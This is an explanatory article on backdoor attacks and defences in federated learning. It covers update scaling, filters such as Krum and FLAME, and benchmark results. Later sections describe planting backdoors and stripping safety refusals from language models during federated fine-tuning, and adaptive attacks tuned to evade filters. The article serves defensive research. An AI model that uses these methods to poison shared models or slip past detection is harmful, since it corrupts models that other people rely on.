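# Adaptive backdoor defences and privacy-preserving computation in federated learning

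## Federated learning, backdoors and the conflict between inspection and privacy

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with its owners. Phones, hospitals or banks each train a copy of the model on their own records, and a central server combines the model updates they send back. Google introduced the method and uses it in its Gboard keyboard. Lyu, Yu and colleagues (2020) distinguish two kinds of deployment in *Privacy and Robustness in Federated Learning*. In one, a handful of organisations with powerful computers take part in most rounds of training. In the other, there may be millions of consumer devices, and any single device is unlikely to take part often. The difference matters for security because a server can build a record of a participant's behaviour only if that participant returns.

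Federated learning has two weaknesses. A participant can send a corrupted contribution that plants a hidden behaviour in the model everyone receives, and the server can infer private data from the contributions it collects. The obvious remedy for the first weakness is to inspect each contribution, but this conflicts with the obvious remedy for the second, which is to prevent such inspection.

### One round of federated averaging

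Most federated systems use federated averaging, or FedAvg, or some variant of it. A round runs as follows.

1. The server sends the current global model, with parameters $\theta^t$, to $K$ clients that it picks at random.
2. Each client $i$ trains the model on its own data, usually for several steps, and arrives at new parameters $\theta_i^t$.
3. The client sends back its update, the change that training made: $\Delta_i^t = \theta_i^t - \theta^t$.
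4. The server averages the updates and adds the result to the global model:

$$\theta^{t+1} = \theta^t + \eta \cdot \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\Delta_i^t$$

Here $\eta$ is the server's learning rate; at $\eta = 1$ the server applies the averaged update in full. In the test configurations of *BackFed*, a benchmark for backdoor attacks and defences (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), the server picks 10 of 100 clients per round for an image task and 100 of 83,293 for next-word prediction on Reddit posts.

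The formula gives every client the same weight. The original FedAvg instead weights client $k$ by its share of the data, $p_k = |D_k| / \sum_j |D_j|$, a form that *FISGuard* (2026) still uses. Dao and colleagues prefer equal weights because the server never sees the datasets, so a client can gain influence by overstating how much data it has. FedSGD is a simpler relative of FedAvg in which each client computes and sends a single gradient from one batch of examples. Much of the research on privacy leaks studies FedSGD, although working systems typically run FedAvg.

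### How a backdoor enters the average

A malicious client is a participant controlled by an attacker, who can make it send any update. Some attackers only want to ruin the model. Others plant a backdoor, which leaves the model behaving normally except on inputs that contain the attacker's trigger. In *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) give the example of a street-sign detector that reads signs accurately but mistakes a stop sign for a speed-limit sign when it has a certain sticker on it. The trigger can also be a natural feature of the input, such as the colour of a car in another of their examples, where the model labels green cars as frogs.

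Two numbers describe the outcome. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants, so if the model classifies 900 of 1,000 stickered stop signs as speed limit signs, the rate is 90%. Main-task accuracy is the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs. The attacker wants both to be high, since a drop in main-task accuracy would reveal the backdoor. A low attack success rate is of little use to the defender if the defence also ruins main-task accuracy.

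Averaging offers some natural protection, because it dilutes each contribution. With ten equally weighted clients and $\eta = 1$, one malicious update enters the model at a tenth of its size. The attacker can undo this by multiplying the update by ten before sending it:

$$\frac{1}{10}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{9}\Delta_i + 10\,\Delta_{\text{mal}}\right) = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{9}\Delta_i + \Delta_{\text{mal}}$$

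Suppose an attacker wants to raise a parameter by 1, while each of the nine honest clients would raise it by 0.1. Without scaling, the average rises by 0.19. If the attacker multiplies its update by ten, the average rises by 1.09, which is the attacker's full change plus 0.09 from the honest clients. Late in training, honest updates are small, so the new global model is close to the one the attacker intended. Researchers call this model replacement. Lyu and colleagues note more generally that one compromised participant can move a mean arbitrarily far.

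A server that can inspect updates can easily spot one ten times as long as the others. Attackers therefore have reason to spread the poisoning over many rounds, so that no single update has to be enormous. Dao and colleagues concentrate on attacks in which the attacker controls a tenth of all clients, and these clients submit poisoned updates whenever the server selects them over 300 rounds.

Inspection is also harder because honest clients' datasets are usually non-IID, meaning that they follow different distributions, so honest updates differ from one another. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya et al., 2025) distinguishes differences in labels, in features and in quantity. For example, one hospital may see mostly one disease, another may use a different scanner, and a third may have a tenth as many patients. An unusual update can therefore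 come from an attacker or from an honest hospital with unusual data, and rejecting the hospital's update deprives the model of data that no other client has.

### What a single update gives away

Training data never leaves the client, but each update is computed from that data. Under some conditions, gradient inversion can reconstruct training examples from the gradient or update they produced.

The principle is easiest to see in a network whose first layer is fully connected and uses ReLU neurons, which output zero unless their input is positive. For each such neuron, the gradient of the weights is $\sum_i c_i x_i$, summed over the examples $x_i$ that activate it, where each $c_i$ is a coefficient. The gradient of the bias is $\sum_i c_i$, with the same coefficients. If only one example in the batch activates the neuron, each sum has a single term, so dividing the weight gradient by the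 bias gradient gives the example $x_i$.

Large batches used to give fair protection, because few examples in them are the only one to activate a particular neuron. Earlier attacks by a server that only observes were usually limited to batches smaller than 64, according to *ARES* (2026). Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, attacked larger batches by repeatedly subtracting recovered examples from the gradient, which leaves other neurons with only one unexplained example. When the server followed the protocol, they recovered on average 99.7% of a batch of 64 ImageNet photographs, 94.7% of a batch of 128, and 17.5% of a batch of 256. When the server tampered with the first layer's biases, they recovered 98% of a batch of 300.

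The tests were narrow, using a two-layer network with 1,000 ReLU neurons and one FedSGD gradient from the client. The paper's abstract describes an "honestly trained network", but the passive tests used random starting weights. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the passive attack recovered 48.4% of a batch of 64 and under 2% of a batch of 128. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi leave FedAvg, and networks that begin with a convolutional layer, to future work. *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (2025) reports that reconstruction becomes significantly harder once clients take several local steps before replying, as in FedAvg. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) mostly uses batches of one, a single local step and deliberately vulnerable targets, so it presents its results as a bound on leakage in an unprotected system and makes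 no claim about the typical case.

Near-perfect reconstruction has been proven for some networks and batch sizes, but it should not be assumed for every federated system. Membership inference is another reason to hide updates. It reveals less than reconstruction, since it only tries to determine whether a particular record was in a client's training data, but that can be sensitive if the dataset is, say, a clinic's list of patients. The attack works because models tend to have lower loss and higher confidence on their training examples than on other examples. Federated learning helps the attacker by supplying a new snapshot of the model every round.

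Bai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *United We Defend*, tested seven such attacks on ten clients that trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on the CIFAR-100 photographs with ordinary FedAvg. They score attacks by AUC, the probability that the attack ranks a random member above a random non-member; guessing gives 0.5. With no defence and evenly spread data, the two strongest attacks reached 0.82 and 0.89. With strongly non-IID data, they reached 0.96 and 0.99. At a rate of one wrongly flagged non-member in a thousand, one of the two attacks identified 76% of members, up from about 13% with evenly spread data. Non-IID data therefore makes honest clients more vulnerable to privacy attacks, as well as making malicious clients harder to detect.

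### Who may attack, and from where

A security guarantee is meaningful only if it specifies which attackers it covers. In backdoor attacks on federated learning, the attackers are malicious clients, which may work together and share triggers. Claims about a defence usually include the number of malicious clients it can tolerate. Dao and colleagues let the attacker control everything on its own clients but assume that it does not know the server's aggregation rule. An adaptive attacker knows the defence and shapes its updates to evade it. This is a harder test, so success against an attacker without that knowledge is weaker evidence that a defence works.

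The mildest privacy assumption is that the server is honest but curious, meaning that it follows the protocol but tries to learn private data from what it sees. A malicious server may also break the protocol, for instance by altering the model it sends to clients so that their updates reveal more. *TIGER* (2026) notes that this permits much stronger extraction, but that clients may detect it if they can audit the model or the protocol. Many phone users cannot do so, so the possibility of detection is less reassuring in a system of a million phones than in one of a few hospitals.

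Collusion between the server and clients weakens protections that look sound against either alone. If a server learns only the sum of ten clients' updates, but nine of the clients tell it what they sent, it can subtract their updates to recover the tenth. Even one colluding client can help. In *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning*, de Carvalho Bertoli (2026) played a malicious server in a red-team exercise of NIST, the US standards institute. One of the four clients had disclosed which records were its own, and he used those records to train an attack on the other three. The attack correctly identified which client, if any, had used a record for 53.4% of 73 soybean genetic records, compared with roughly 26% for random assignment. The set-up favoured the attacker because each record had 125,767 gene variants, each client had few records, and 100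 training passes over so little data make a model memorise it.

Some protocols divide the server's job among several servers. Their privacy depends on the assumption that these servers do not collude by pooling what they hold.

The literature often calls any participant that departs from the protocol "Byzantine", which blurs different kinds of attack. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Averaging with Byzantine Aggregators in Asynchronous Networks* (2026) distinguishes attacks on the confidentiality of updates, the correctness of the computed sum, and the model itself. A protocol can be proven secure against the first two and still include a poisoned update in the sum. One party can also combine these roles. *Byzantine Outside, Curious Inside* (2025) describes a client that manipulates its own updates to reconstruct other clients' data, and finds that a defence used wrongly can improve the reconstructed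 images by 10–15%.

### Where a defence can act

A defence against backdoors can act at four points in the process, and they differ in what the defender has to see.

| Place | What the defence does | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| During client training | Honest clients train in a way that resists the backdoor, or add noise to their updates | The client's own data and model |
| Before aggregation | The server looks for suspicious updates and removes them or reduces their effect | Individual updates, usually side by side |
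| In the aggregation rule | The server replaces the average with a rule that outliers move less, such as the median of each parameter | Individual updates |
| On the finished model | The server limits the size of the model's weights, adds noise or repairs the model | The aggregated model |

Client-side defences and defences applied to the finished model, in the first and last rows, fit easily with privacy, but both have limits. A malicious client will not run the defence that the server asks for, so client-side methods depend on honest clients outweighing it. Defences applied to the finished model start after the malicious update has been mixed in. Lyu and colleagues point out that many backdoor defences from centralised machine learning clean the training data or search it for triggers, but a federated server has no training data. To make up for this, some defences give the server a small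 trusted dataset, called clean reference data. Dao and colleagues consider this assumption unrealistic and contrary to the privacy that federated learning is meant to provide.

That leaves the two middle rows, where the server can still tell one client from another. Dao and colleagues accordingly assume a trustworthy server that sees every update unencoded. *Privacy-Preserving and Verifiable Approximate Distributed Coded Computing* (2026) observes that robust aggregation methods typically assume access to raw or lightly processed updates. Adaptive defences, which change their thresholds, weights or rules during training, need this access in every round because the updates are mostly what they adapt to.

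Secure aggregation is a protocol that lets the server learn the sum of the clients' updates but no individual update. Suppose that one client sends a change of 10 in some parameter and nine clients send 0. The sum is 10, as it would be if all ten clients had each sent 1. The server therefore cannot tell from the sum whether one client dictated the result or all ten agreed. *CQSA* (2026) describes this as blinding the server to individual updates, which limits its ability to detect malicious clients. Averaging is already vulnerable to a single extreme update, and secure aggregation removes the usual defence of inspecting each update.

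Replacing the sum with a more robust rule is also difficult. Secure aggregation protocols mainly compute linear functions such as sums, while a median requires comparisons between clients. *Pushing Forward Multi-Secret-Key Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* (2026) calls it unclear whether robust rules are compatible with existing protocols. *Practical Framework for Privacy-Preserving and Byzantine-robust Federated Learning* (2025) identifies only a few schemes that attempt to combine robustness with privacy, including some that split each update between two servers, which then run the checks jointly without either seeing the update.

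## Why fixed defences fail

The first defences to examine individual updates used fixed rules. The operator chooses a rule and its settings before training starts, and the server applies them unchanged in every round. Each rule assumes something about what honest updates look like, and it fails when the attacker or the clients' data makes that assumption false.

### Six fixed rules

Coordinate-wise median and trimmed mean treat each parameter separately. Suppose five clients propose changes of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 10 to one parameter, and the 10 comes from a malicious client. The plain average is 2.84, while the median is the middle value, 1.1. Trimmed mean drops a set number of the highest and lowest values and averages the rest. Dropping one at each end also gives 1.1. Both rules work well when honest values lie close together and malicious values lie outside them. If the malicious client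 sends 1.2 instead of 10, both rules still give 1.1, but the honest clients alone would give 1.05. That shift is small, but an attacker can produce similar shifts across millions of parameters and many rounds.

Krum compares whole updates by adding up each one's distances to its $n-m-2$ nearest neighbours, where $n$ is the number of updates and $m$ is the number of malicious updates the operator wants to withstand. The server applies the update with the lowest total to the global model and discards the rest. A variant called Multi-Krum averages several updates with low totals. Krum requires $n > 2m+2$, and it works only if honest updates form the tightest group.

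Fixed norm clipping limits the length of each update to a bound $C$:

$$\Delta_i \leftarrow \Delta_i \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert\Delta_i\rVert_2}\right)$$

Clipping at $C=2$ shrinks an update of length 10 to length 2 and leaves an update of length 1 unchanged. It never changes an update's direction, so it helps only if some value of $C$ is large enough for honest clients to train the model but too small for an attacker to plant a backdoor.

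Robust learning rate uses the signs of the changes. For each parameter, the server counts how many clients' changes would raise it and how many would lower it. If the margin is below a preset threshold, the server moves the parameter in the direction opposite to the average change. With ten clients split six to four, the margin is two, so a threshold of four would cause a reversal. The rule depends on honest clients mostly agreeing on direction, so that a narrow margin suggests interference.

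In FLTrust, the server computes its own update from clean reference data and weights each client's update by how closely it resembles the server's. This assumes that honest clients hold data similar to the server's. Dao and colleagues reject that assumption and report no results for FLTrust.

All six rules work less well on non-IID data because honest updates are more spread out. *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* (Fang and Chen, 2023) notes that robust aggregation usually assumes IID data, and reports the accuracy of several defences when there is no attack. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, plain averaging reached 71.7% accuracy and robust learning rate 65.6%. Bulyan, which combines selection like Krum's with trimming, reached 61.0%. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the figures were 37.8%, 33.2% and 28.9%. An operator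 who tightens a rule to stop more attacks loses accuracy in every round, including rounds with no attacker.

### Repeated attacks and a single scaled attack

Dao and colleagues built BackFed because researchers had tested attacks and defences under incompatible settings, sometimes with faulty code. For example, Dao's team found that the official code for the A3FL attack allowed poisoned images to have impossible pixel values. The attack became much weaker once they fixed the error.

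Their main test divides the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images unevenly among 100 clients, who train ResNet-18. The server trains the model by plain averaging for 2,000 rounds, then runs the defence for 300 rounds without an attacker so that the model adjusts to it. During the 300-round attack that follows, 10 of the 100 clients are malicious, and the server selects 10 of the 100 each round. The malicious clients put the trigger on 20 of every 64 training images. The main score is the average attack success rate over the last 30 rounds of the attack.

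Dao and colleagues also tested a single-shot attack, in which the malicious clients take part in only one round and scale up their updates. The table gives the success rates of both attacks on CIFAR-10, with a fixed pixel pattern as the trigger.

| Rule | Repeated attack | Single scaled attack |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 58.2% | 99.4% |
| Median | 59.5% | 49.8% |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6% | 0.8% |
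| Krum | 5.1% | 75.8% |
| Norm clipping | 48.9% | 0.0% |
| Robust learning rate | 11.3% | 0.0% |

Trimmed mean almost eliminates the scaled attack because scaling produces extreme values, which the server drops. In the repeated attack, most of a malicious client's images are clean, so its update stays near the honest ones. Trimming then has no extreme malicious values to remove, and the attack succeeds more often than under plain averaging. Against this attack, trimmed mean helps only once the attacker stops. The backdoor then faded faster, staying above 50% success for 20 rounds, compared with 263 under plain averaging.

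Krum has the opposite weakness. The scaled updates are far from the honest ones but close to one another, so they can form the tightest group, and Krum then uses one of them as the whole change to the model.

Dao and colleagues conclude that Krum is reliable against repeated attacks and fails against single-shot ones, but their results include exceptions to both claims. On FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters divided by writer, Krum held the single scaled attack to 0.6% success. Against a repeated edge-case attack, which uses rare natural inputs as the trigger, Krum allowed 32.5% success on CIFAR-10 and 96.5% on FEMNIST. The dataset or trigger can therefore matter as much as the attack schedule.

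Unlike the other defences, robust learning rate has low scores in both columns, but the attack success rate still reached 100% in at least one round of the repeated attack, and Dao and colleagues record a backdoor lifespan of 97 rounds after the attack. The rule can also greatly reduce the model's accuracy, which makes a low attack success rate much less useful. When they trained an image model from scratch with no attacker, it reached 27.9% accuracy with robust learning rate, compared with 74.8% for plain averaging, 70.8% for trimmed mean and 68.2% for Krum. The attack tests began from a trained model, so accuracy there may have been higher.

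Norm clipping reduced accuracy much less, scoring 73.3% in the same test, and stopped the scaled attack completely. But it lowered the repeated attack's success rate by only nine percentage points, because clipping has little effect on malicious updates of ordinary length. On CIFAR-10, no fixed rule stopped both attacks without a large loss of accuracy.

### When removing most malicious updates is not enough

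A server can remove most malicious updates and still fail to stop a backdoor attack. Dao and colleagues gave Multi-Krum the number of malicious updates in each round, which no real server would know, and had it remove that many updates. Against an attack called IBA on CIFAR-10, it removed 81.8% of malicious updates, but the attack success rate was still 100%.

The 18% of malicious updates that Multi-Krum missed cannot alone explain why this attack succeeded more often than the one with a fixed trigger. The server picks one malicious client per round on average, so it receives about 300 malicious updates over the attack, and roughly 55 get through. But Multi-Krum removed a similar share, 83.0%, in the fixed-trigger attack, and the success rate there fell to 12.2%.

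The trigger is probably the rest of the explanation. In IBA, malicious clients train a generator that fits the trigger to features the global model already associates with the target class. Dao and colleagues found that such triggers worked on up to 60% of CIFAR-10 test images before any poisoning. Much of the attack therefore exploits a weakness in the honestly trained model, which filtering updates cannot remove. The few malicious updates that a filter misses then need to change the model far less than they would if the trigger were an arbitrary pattern of pixels. Attack success rates also partly measure how easily the trigger fools a clean model, so a fair test should report the success rate before poisoning.

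Some claims in the BackFed paper again go beyond its results. Dao and colleagues write that IBA and A3FL, which also optimises its trigger, reduce every detector's precision and recall to "near-random or ineffective levels". But Multi-Krum's precision and recall were above 80% against both. BackdoorIndicator, another detector, found 93.5% of malicious updates under A3FL and held the attack to 17.2%, though only about one in eight of the updates it flagged was malicious. The paper also states that Multi-Krum held edge-case attacks below 20%, but its results give 35.4%.

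Detection also depends heavily on the dataset. On FEMNIST, Multi-Krum found only 26.3% of malicious updates in the fixed-trigger attack and 0.2% in the IBA attack, even though the server was again told how many to remove. Each round, the server picks 30 of 3,550 writers, whose handwriting differs. Their honest updates therefore also differ, and Multi-Krum cannot reliably distinguish this variation from an attack by measuring how far each update is from its neighbours.

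### The gap between filtering and repair

Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hammer and Anvil*, offer a general argument for why such defences fail. They describe each attack by a single quantity, $\delta$, which is the distance between the expected average of the malicious updates and that of the honest ones:

$$\delta = \left\lVert\, \mathbb{E}\left[\bar{\Delta}_{\text{mal}}\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\bar{\Delta}_{\text{honest}}\right] \right\rVert_2$$

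Outlier filters and robust aggregation, together called the anvil, work best when $\delta$ is large, because malicious updates then stand out or the aggregation rule caps their effect. Each such defence stops the backdoor when $\delta$ is above some threshold $\delta_1$. An attacker can always try to stay below that threshold, because a filter must accept some updates for the model to learn.

The hammer is a repair step after aggregation, in which the server trains the finished model a little further on clean reference data. If $\delta$ is small, the backdoor is only weakly embedded in the model's weights, and a little training removes it. If $\delta$ is large, removing it takes so much training that the model loses what it learned from the clients and comes to resemble one trained only on the server's small dataset. Repair therefore works only below some threshold $\delta_2$.

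A server that only filters is open to attacks at distances below $\delta_1$, and a server that only repairs is open to attacks above $\delta_2$. A server that does both is open only to attacks with $\delta_2 < \delta < \delta_1$. For example, if the filter stops everything above 5 and repair removes everything below 3, an attack at 4 survives both. If repair worked up to 6, no attack would survive. Fenaux and colleagues conjecture that some pairs of defences leave no such gap. The two defences must be of different kinds. Fine-tuning and pruning are both repairs, so a server that combines them is still open to attacks at distances beyond what they can repair.

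They tested the argument with 20 clients training ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The attacker knew the server's rule and settings and saw every honest update before sending its own. They counted a defence as broken when the attack succeeded on more than half of the images containing the trigger. For the repair step, the server had 2,000 clean images, which was 4% of the training data and less than the average client held. It trained on these images with a varying learning rate and clipped gradients, because the high learning rates in an earlier version had destroyed federated models.

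The middle columns of the table give the smallest number of malicious clients that broke each defence alone, and the attack success rate with that number. The last column gives the result after adding repair.

| Defence | Clients needed, of 20 | Attack success | With repair added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm clipping | 1 | 90.5% | Broken by 4 clients (67.9%) |
| Krum | 1 | 97.3% | 26.9% with 8 clients |
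| FLAME | 2 | 55.6% | 13.7% with 8 clients |
| Median-of-means | 2 | 99.8% | Broken by 2 clients (84.7%) |
| Multi-Metrics | 4 | 98.9% | 35.5% with 8 clients |
| Repair alone | 1 | 87.5% | |

FLAME clusters updates by direction, clips them and adds noise. Median-of-means averages the updates within random groups of clients, then takes the median of those averages. Multi-Metrics scores updates by three measures of distance and keeps the best 30%. With eight malicious clients, the attack succeeded more than 98% of the time against every defence used alone.

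Krum did much better in BackFed, where it allowed only 5.1% success in the repeated attack. The two set-ups differ in several ways, but an important difference is that the BackFed attacker does not know the aggregation rule. An attacker who can calculate Krum's choice in advance can send the most harmful update that Krum will still select. Krum's good score in the benchmark is therefore weak evidence of how it would perform against an adaptive attacker.

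The evidence covers fewer defences than the paper's summary suggests. Fenaux and colleagues designed attacks on 13 defences and claim that the attacks break them, but they tested only seven. One is their own repair method, and another is a variant of median-of-means. They reasonably predict that the six untested defences would fail, because those rely on the same principles as the ones they tested.

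### How far the combined defence holds

FLAME, Krum and Multi-Metrics were much harder to defeat when the server also repaired the model, and each withstood eight malicious clients out of 20. They did so again when Fenaux and colleagues distributed CIFAR-10 unevenly, with attack success between 12.6% and 37.9%, and on MNIST, with attack success between 11.7% and 37.1%. Repair did not help median-of-means, which two malicious clients still defeated. This is consistent with the theory, which requires the two defences to be a suitable pair.

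Fenaux and colleagues call the three successful combinations "undefeated", but this means only that the attack success rate stayed below 50%. By that standard, a street-sign detector that misread a third of stickered stop signs would count as defended. Simple attacks that ignored the defence usually succeeded only 3% to 4% of the time against the same combinations, so the adaptive attack still had a considerable effect. The combinations also reduced main-task accuracy. With eight malicious clients, accuracy was 84.6% for the undefended model, 79.6% for Multi-Metrics with repair, 76.0% for Krum and 74.9% for FLAME, which was the safest combination.

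Fenaux and colleagues assume that the attacker sees other clients' updates before sending its own, which would rarely happen in practice. They justify this by analogy with cryptography, where a scheme that withstands the strongest attacker also withstands weaker ones. That reasoning supports the combined defence better than it supports their verdict on the others, because a defence that fails against an attacker who sees everything may still hold against one who has to guess what honest clients will send.

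The attacks on Krum, FLAME and Multi-Metrics all use the honest updates. The attack on norm clipping needs only the clipping bound, because the malicious client sends an update of the maximum permitted length. An attacker may well know the bound, particularly in systems where clients must prove that a hidden update respects it. The attack on norm clipping is therefore the easiest of these to use in practice. Lowering the bound would weaken the attack, but it would also slow honest training.

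The combined defence was tested only against attacks tuned to evade the filter, not against attacks designed to defeat the filter and the repair together. Fenaux and colleagues argue that an attack that is optimal against the filter is also optimal against the combination, because in both cases the attacker needs the largest $\delta$ that passes the filter. This follows if distance is all that matters, but two updates at the same distance can point in different directions, and one backdoor may survive further training better than another. An attacker who optimised for survival as well as distance might therefore do better.

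BackFed's single scaled attack also raises doubts about using distance alone. According to the theory, filters become more effective as $\delta$ grows, but Krum did much worse against the scaled updates than against the subtle ones. The theory assumes that most updates are honest. In that attack, all of the malicious clients joined the same round, so they may have outnumbered the honest ones among the ten that the server selected. If so, the result is consistent with the theory, but malicious clients can form a majority in a single round even when 90% of all clients are honest.

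The combined defence needs clean data from the same distribution as the clients' data. Fenaux and colleagues suggest using public data or getting data from volunteers or a single trusted client. A group of hospitals might agree on a trusted member, though one hospital's patients may not resemble those of the others. A system of phones has no obvious candidate for a trusted client. The server does not need to know the trigger, because it can stop the repair when accuracy on clean images is highest. In their tests, this was also the best stopping point among those that kept attack success below 50%.

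### Federated fine-tuning of language models

Most of this evidence comes from small image models, but Dao and colleagues attacked two small language models, one that predicts the next word in Reddit comments and one that classifies the sentiment of tweets. Scaled attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time, and the backdoors lasted for the next 200 rounds. Dao and colleagues tested no defences on either model.

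Clients that work with large language models usually fine-tune an existing model, often with LoRA, which saves computing and communication by freezing the original weights and learning two small matrices $A$ and $B$ for each adapted layer. The product $AB$ is the change to that layer. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2026) show in *Low Rank Comes with Low Security* that the two matrices can each look normal while their product is harmful, so a filter that checks them separately can miss the harmful change.

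Two recent studies of models with about seven billion parameters reach different conclusions about existing filters. In *FedGraph*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned versions of Llama 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral with ten clients, of which up to four were malicious. In one test, the backdoor made Llama respond with negative sentiment when the input contained the trigger. Across five attacks, success rates were 44% to 92% under plain averaging, 49% to 88% under FLAME, and 53% to 94% under FreqFed, a filter that analyses the frequency components of updates. Both filters flagged a larger share of honest updates than of malicious ones in nearly every case. FLAME, for example, flagged 40% to 61% of honest updates and 8% to 31% of malicious ones.

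Chen and colleagues attribute this to a reversal of the usual pattern. Malicious clients share a goal, so their updates resemble one another, while honest clients' updates spread out. An outlier filter therefore removes honest clients. Chen and colleagues' method links clients whose updates have a cosine similarity above 0.8 and looks for clients with an unusual position in the resulting network. It found 95.5% of malicious updates and flagged 2.3% of honest ones in the same test. Krum relies on the opposite assumption about honest clients and favours updates with close neighbours. An attacker who knew how Chen and colleagues' method works could try to make malicious updates less alike, but they tested existing attacks that do not adapt.

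The results from Chen and colleagues also need caution because the models may have been damaged. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, and a model that guessed evenly among all its tokens would have a perplexity equal to its vocabulary size. Plain averaging gave a perplexity of about 256,000, larger than the vocabulary of any of the three models, and even the new defence gave 353. Unless the measurement was wrong, the models had largely lost the ability to predict text, so the comparison is weak evidence about how the defences would perform on working models. Chen and colleagues did not test Krum, median or trimmed mean.

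*Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (Zhao, Hu and Liu, 2026) tested Krum using Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B. All ten clients were honest, but some unknowingly trained on poisoned examples from public or crowd-sourced data. Without a defence, the attack succeeded between 93% and 99.5% of the time when poisoned examples made up 10% of the training data and were scattered across it, and more than 70% of the time when they made up only 2%.

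Krum and FreqFed kept attack success near zero as long as fewer than half the clients had poisoned data. FoundationFL, which adds synthetic updates before applying a robust rule, did not. Once more than half the clients had poisoned data, all three failed. The abstract's description of existing defences as "fundamentally ineffective" against this threat is too strong for the results below one half. But when most clients have trained on the same bad data, failure is hard to avoid for any defence that compares clients, even if those clients are honest, because updates that carry the backdoor are then the normal ones.

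FreqFed worked in one study and failed in the other. Zhao and colleagues gave every client data from the same distribution and trained for 100 rounds, while Chen and colleagues used non-IID data, 20 rounds and clients that deliberately enlarged their malicious updates. Either study alone would mislead readers about how well fixed filters work on language models.

Repair also has some support, although from a different kind of attack. In *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning*, Ye, Chai and colleagues (2024) had malicious clients train a model to answer harmful requests without a trigger. This lowered the share of safe responses by up to 70 percentage points, and six existing defences recovered at most 4 points. Ye and colleagues explain that honest and malicious clients were both teaching the model to answer requests directly and in detail, so their updates looked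 alike. Fine-tuning the aggregated model on safe examples recovered up to 69 points.

The server could generate those examples with the language model it was repairing, so it did not need private clean data. This makes the main requirement of *Hammer and Anvil* only somewhat easier to meet for language models. Ye and colleagues knew they wanted to restore the model's refusal of harmful requests, but a defender facing a backdoor does not know the trigger or the behaviour it sets off. Examples that contain neither may leave the backdoor in place.

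## Defences that reset their thresholds every round

Honest updates usually get shorter as a model converges, so a clipping bound that suits the tenth round may be far too loose by the five-hundredth. A server can avoid this problem by computing its settings each round from that round's updates. This is the simplest kind of adaptive defence, and it needs no clean reference data and no memory of earlier rounds. But malicious clients send some of the updates, so they can influence the threshold that the server applies to them.

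### How FLAME works

Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2021), in *FLAME*, combined clustering, clipping and noise. In each round the server does the following.

1. It computes the cosine distance between every pair of clients. The distance is 0 for two vectors that point the same way, 1 for two at right angles and 2 for opposites.
2. It runs a clustering algorithm, HDBSCAN, to find one dense group that contains more than half of the clients, and discards everyone outside it. HDBSCAN works out from the data how close together the members of a group should be.
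3. It measures the length $e_i$ of every update, including the rejected ones, and takes the median as the clipping bound: $S_t = \operatorname{median}(e_1, \dots, e_n)$. It then clips the accepted updates to $S_t$.
4. It averages the clipped updates and adds Gaussian noise to every parameter of the new model, with standard deviation $\sigma_t = \lambda S_t$.

Suppose five updates have lengths 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 9.0, and all five pass the clustering step. The bound is 1.2. The longest update shrinks to 13% of its length, the one of length 1.3 shrinks slightly, and the other three don't change. A malicious update of length 1.2 would therefore pass unchanged.

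With $\lambda = 0.001$, the value Nguyen and colleagues used for images, the noise on each parameter has a standard deviation of only 0.0012. But their CIFAR-10 model has about 2.7 million parameters, so the whole noise vector is about 1.6 times as long as the clipping bound. It does less damage than an update of that length would because it points in a random direction. The formula for $\lambda$ comes from differential privacy, which limits how much one participant's data can change the output, but the chosen settings are so loose that the limit is almost meaningless.

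Nguyen and colleagues argue that an attacker cannot affect FLAME's clustering by scaling an update, since scaling does not change the update's direction. But their pseudocode computes cosine distances between the clients' whole models, $\theta + \Delta_i$, and scaling $\Delta_i$ does change the direction of that sum. An implementation that clusters updates could therefore reject different clients from one that clusters whole models.

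### What each step of FLAME contributes

In the paper's own tests, resetting the bound worked much better than fixing it. On network traffic from smart-home devices, a fixed bound of 0.5 stopped the backdoor but reduced main-task accuracy to zero. A fixed bound of 10 let the attack succeed every time once malicious clients had poisoned at least 35% of their data. The median bound, which is reset every round, kept attack success at zero and accuracy high.

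Nguyen and colleagues test FLAME mostly against constrain-and-scale, an attack that trains malicious updates to stay close to honest ones. With no defence, the attack succeeded between 82% and 100% of the time on Reddit text, CIFAR-10 and the device traffic. FLAME reduced this to zero on all three. With FLAME, three other backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10 succeeded between 0.5% and 4.0% of the time. Accuracy fell by less than 0.4% only in the constrain-and-scale tests, although they report this for all experiments. Under the edge-case attack, accuracy was 79.3% with FLAME and 84.3% without it.

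The clustering step rejected many honest clients. On both Reddit and CIFAR-10, more than three quarters of the rejected models were honest, and on the device traffic about 40% were. These figures come from what the paper calls the true positive rate, though it defines this as the share of rejected models that were malicious. So many honest clients were rejected partly because the accepted group needs to contain only just over half of the clients, which can leave nearly half outside.

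In one test, Nguyen and colleagues had 80 of 200 clients poison varying amounts of their data, between 5% and 20%, so that no clear gap separated malicious updates from honest ones. The filter caught almost none of the malicious clients and rejected about 80 honest ones, which increased the malicious share from 40% of all clients to about two thirds of those accepted. The attack succeeded every time when filtering was the only defence, but never when clipping and noise were added.

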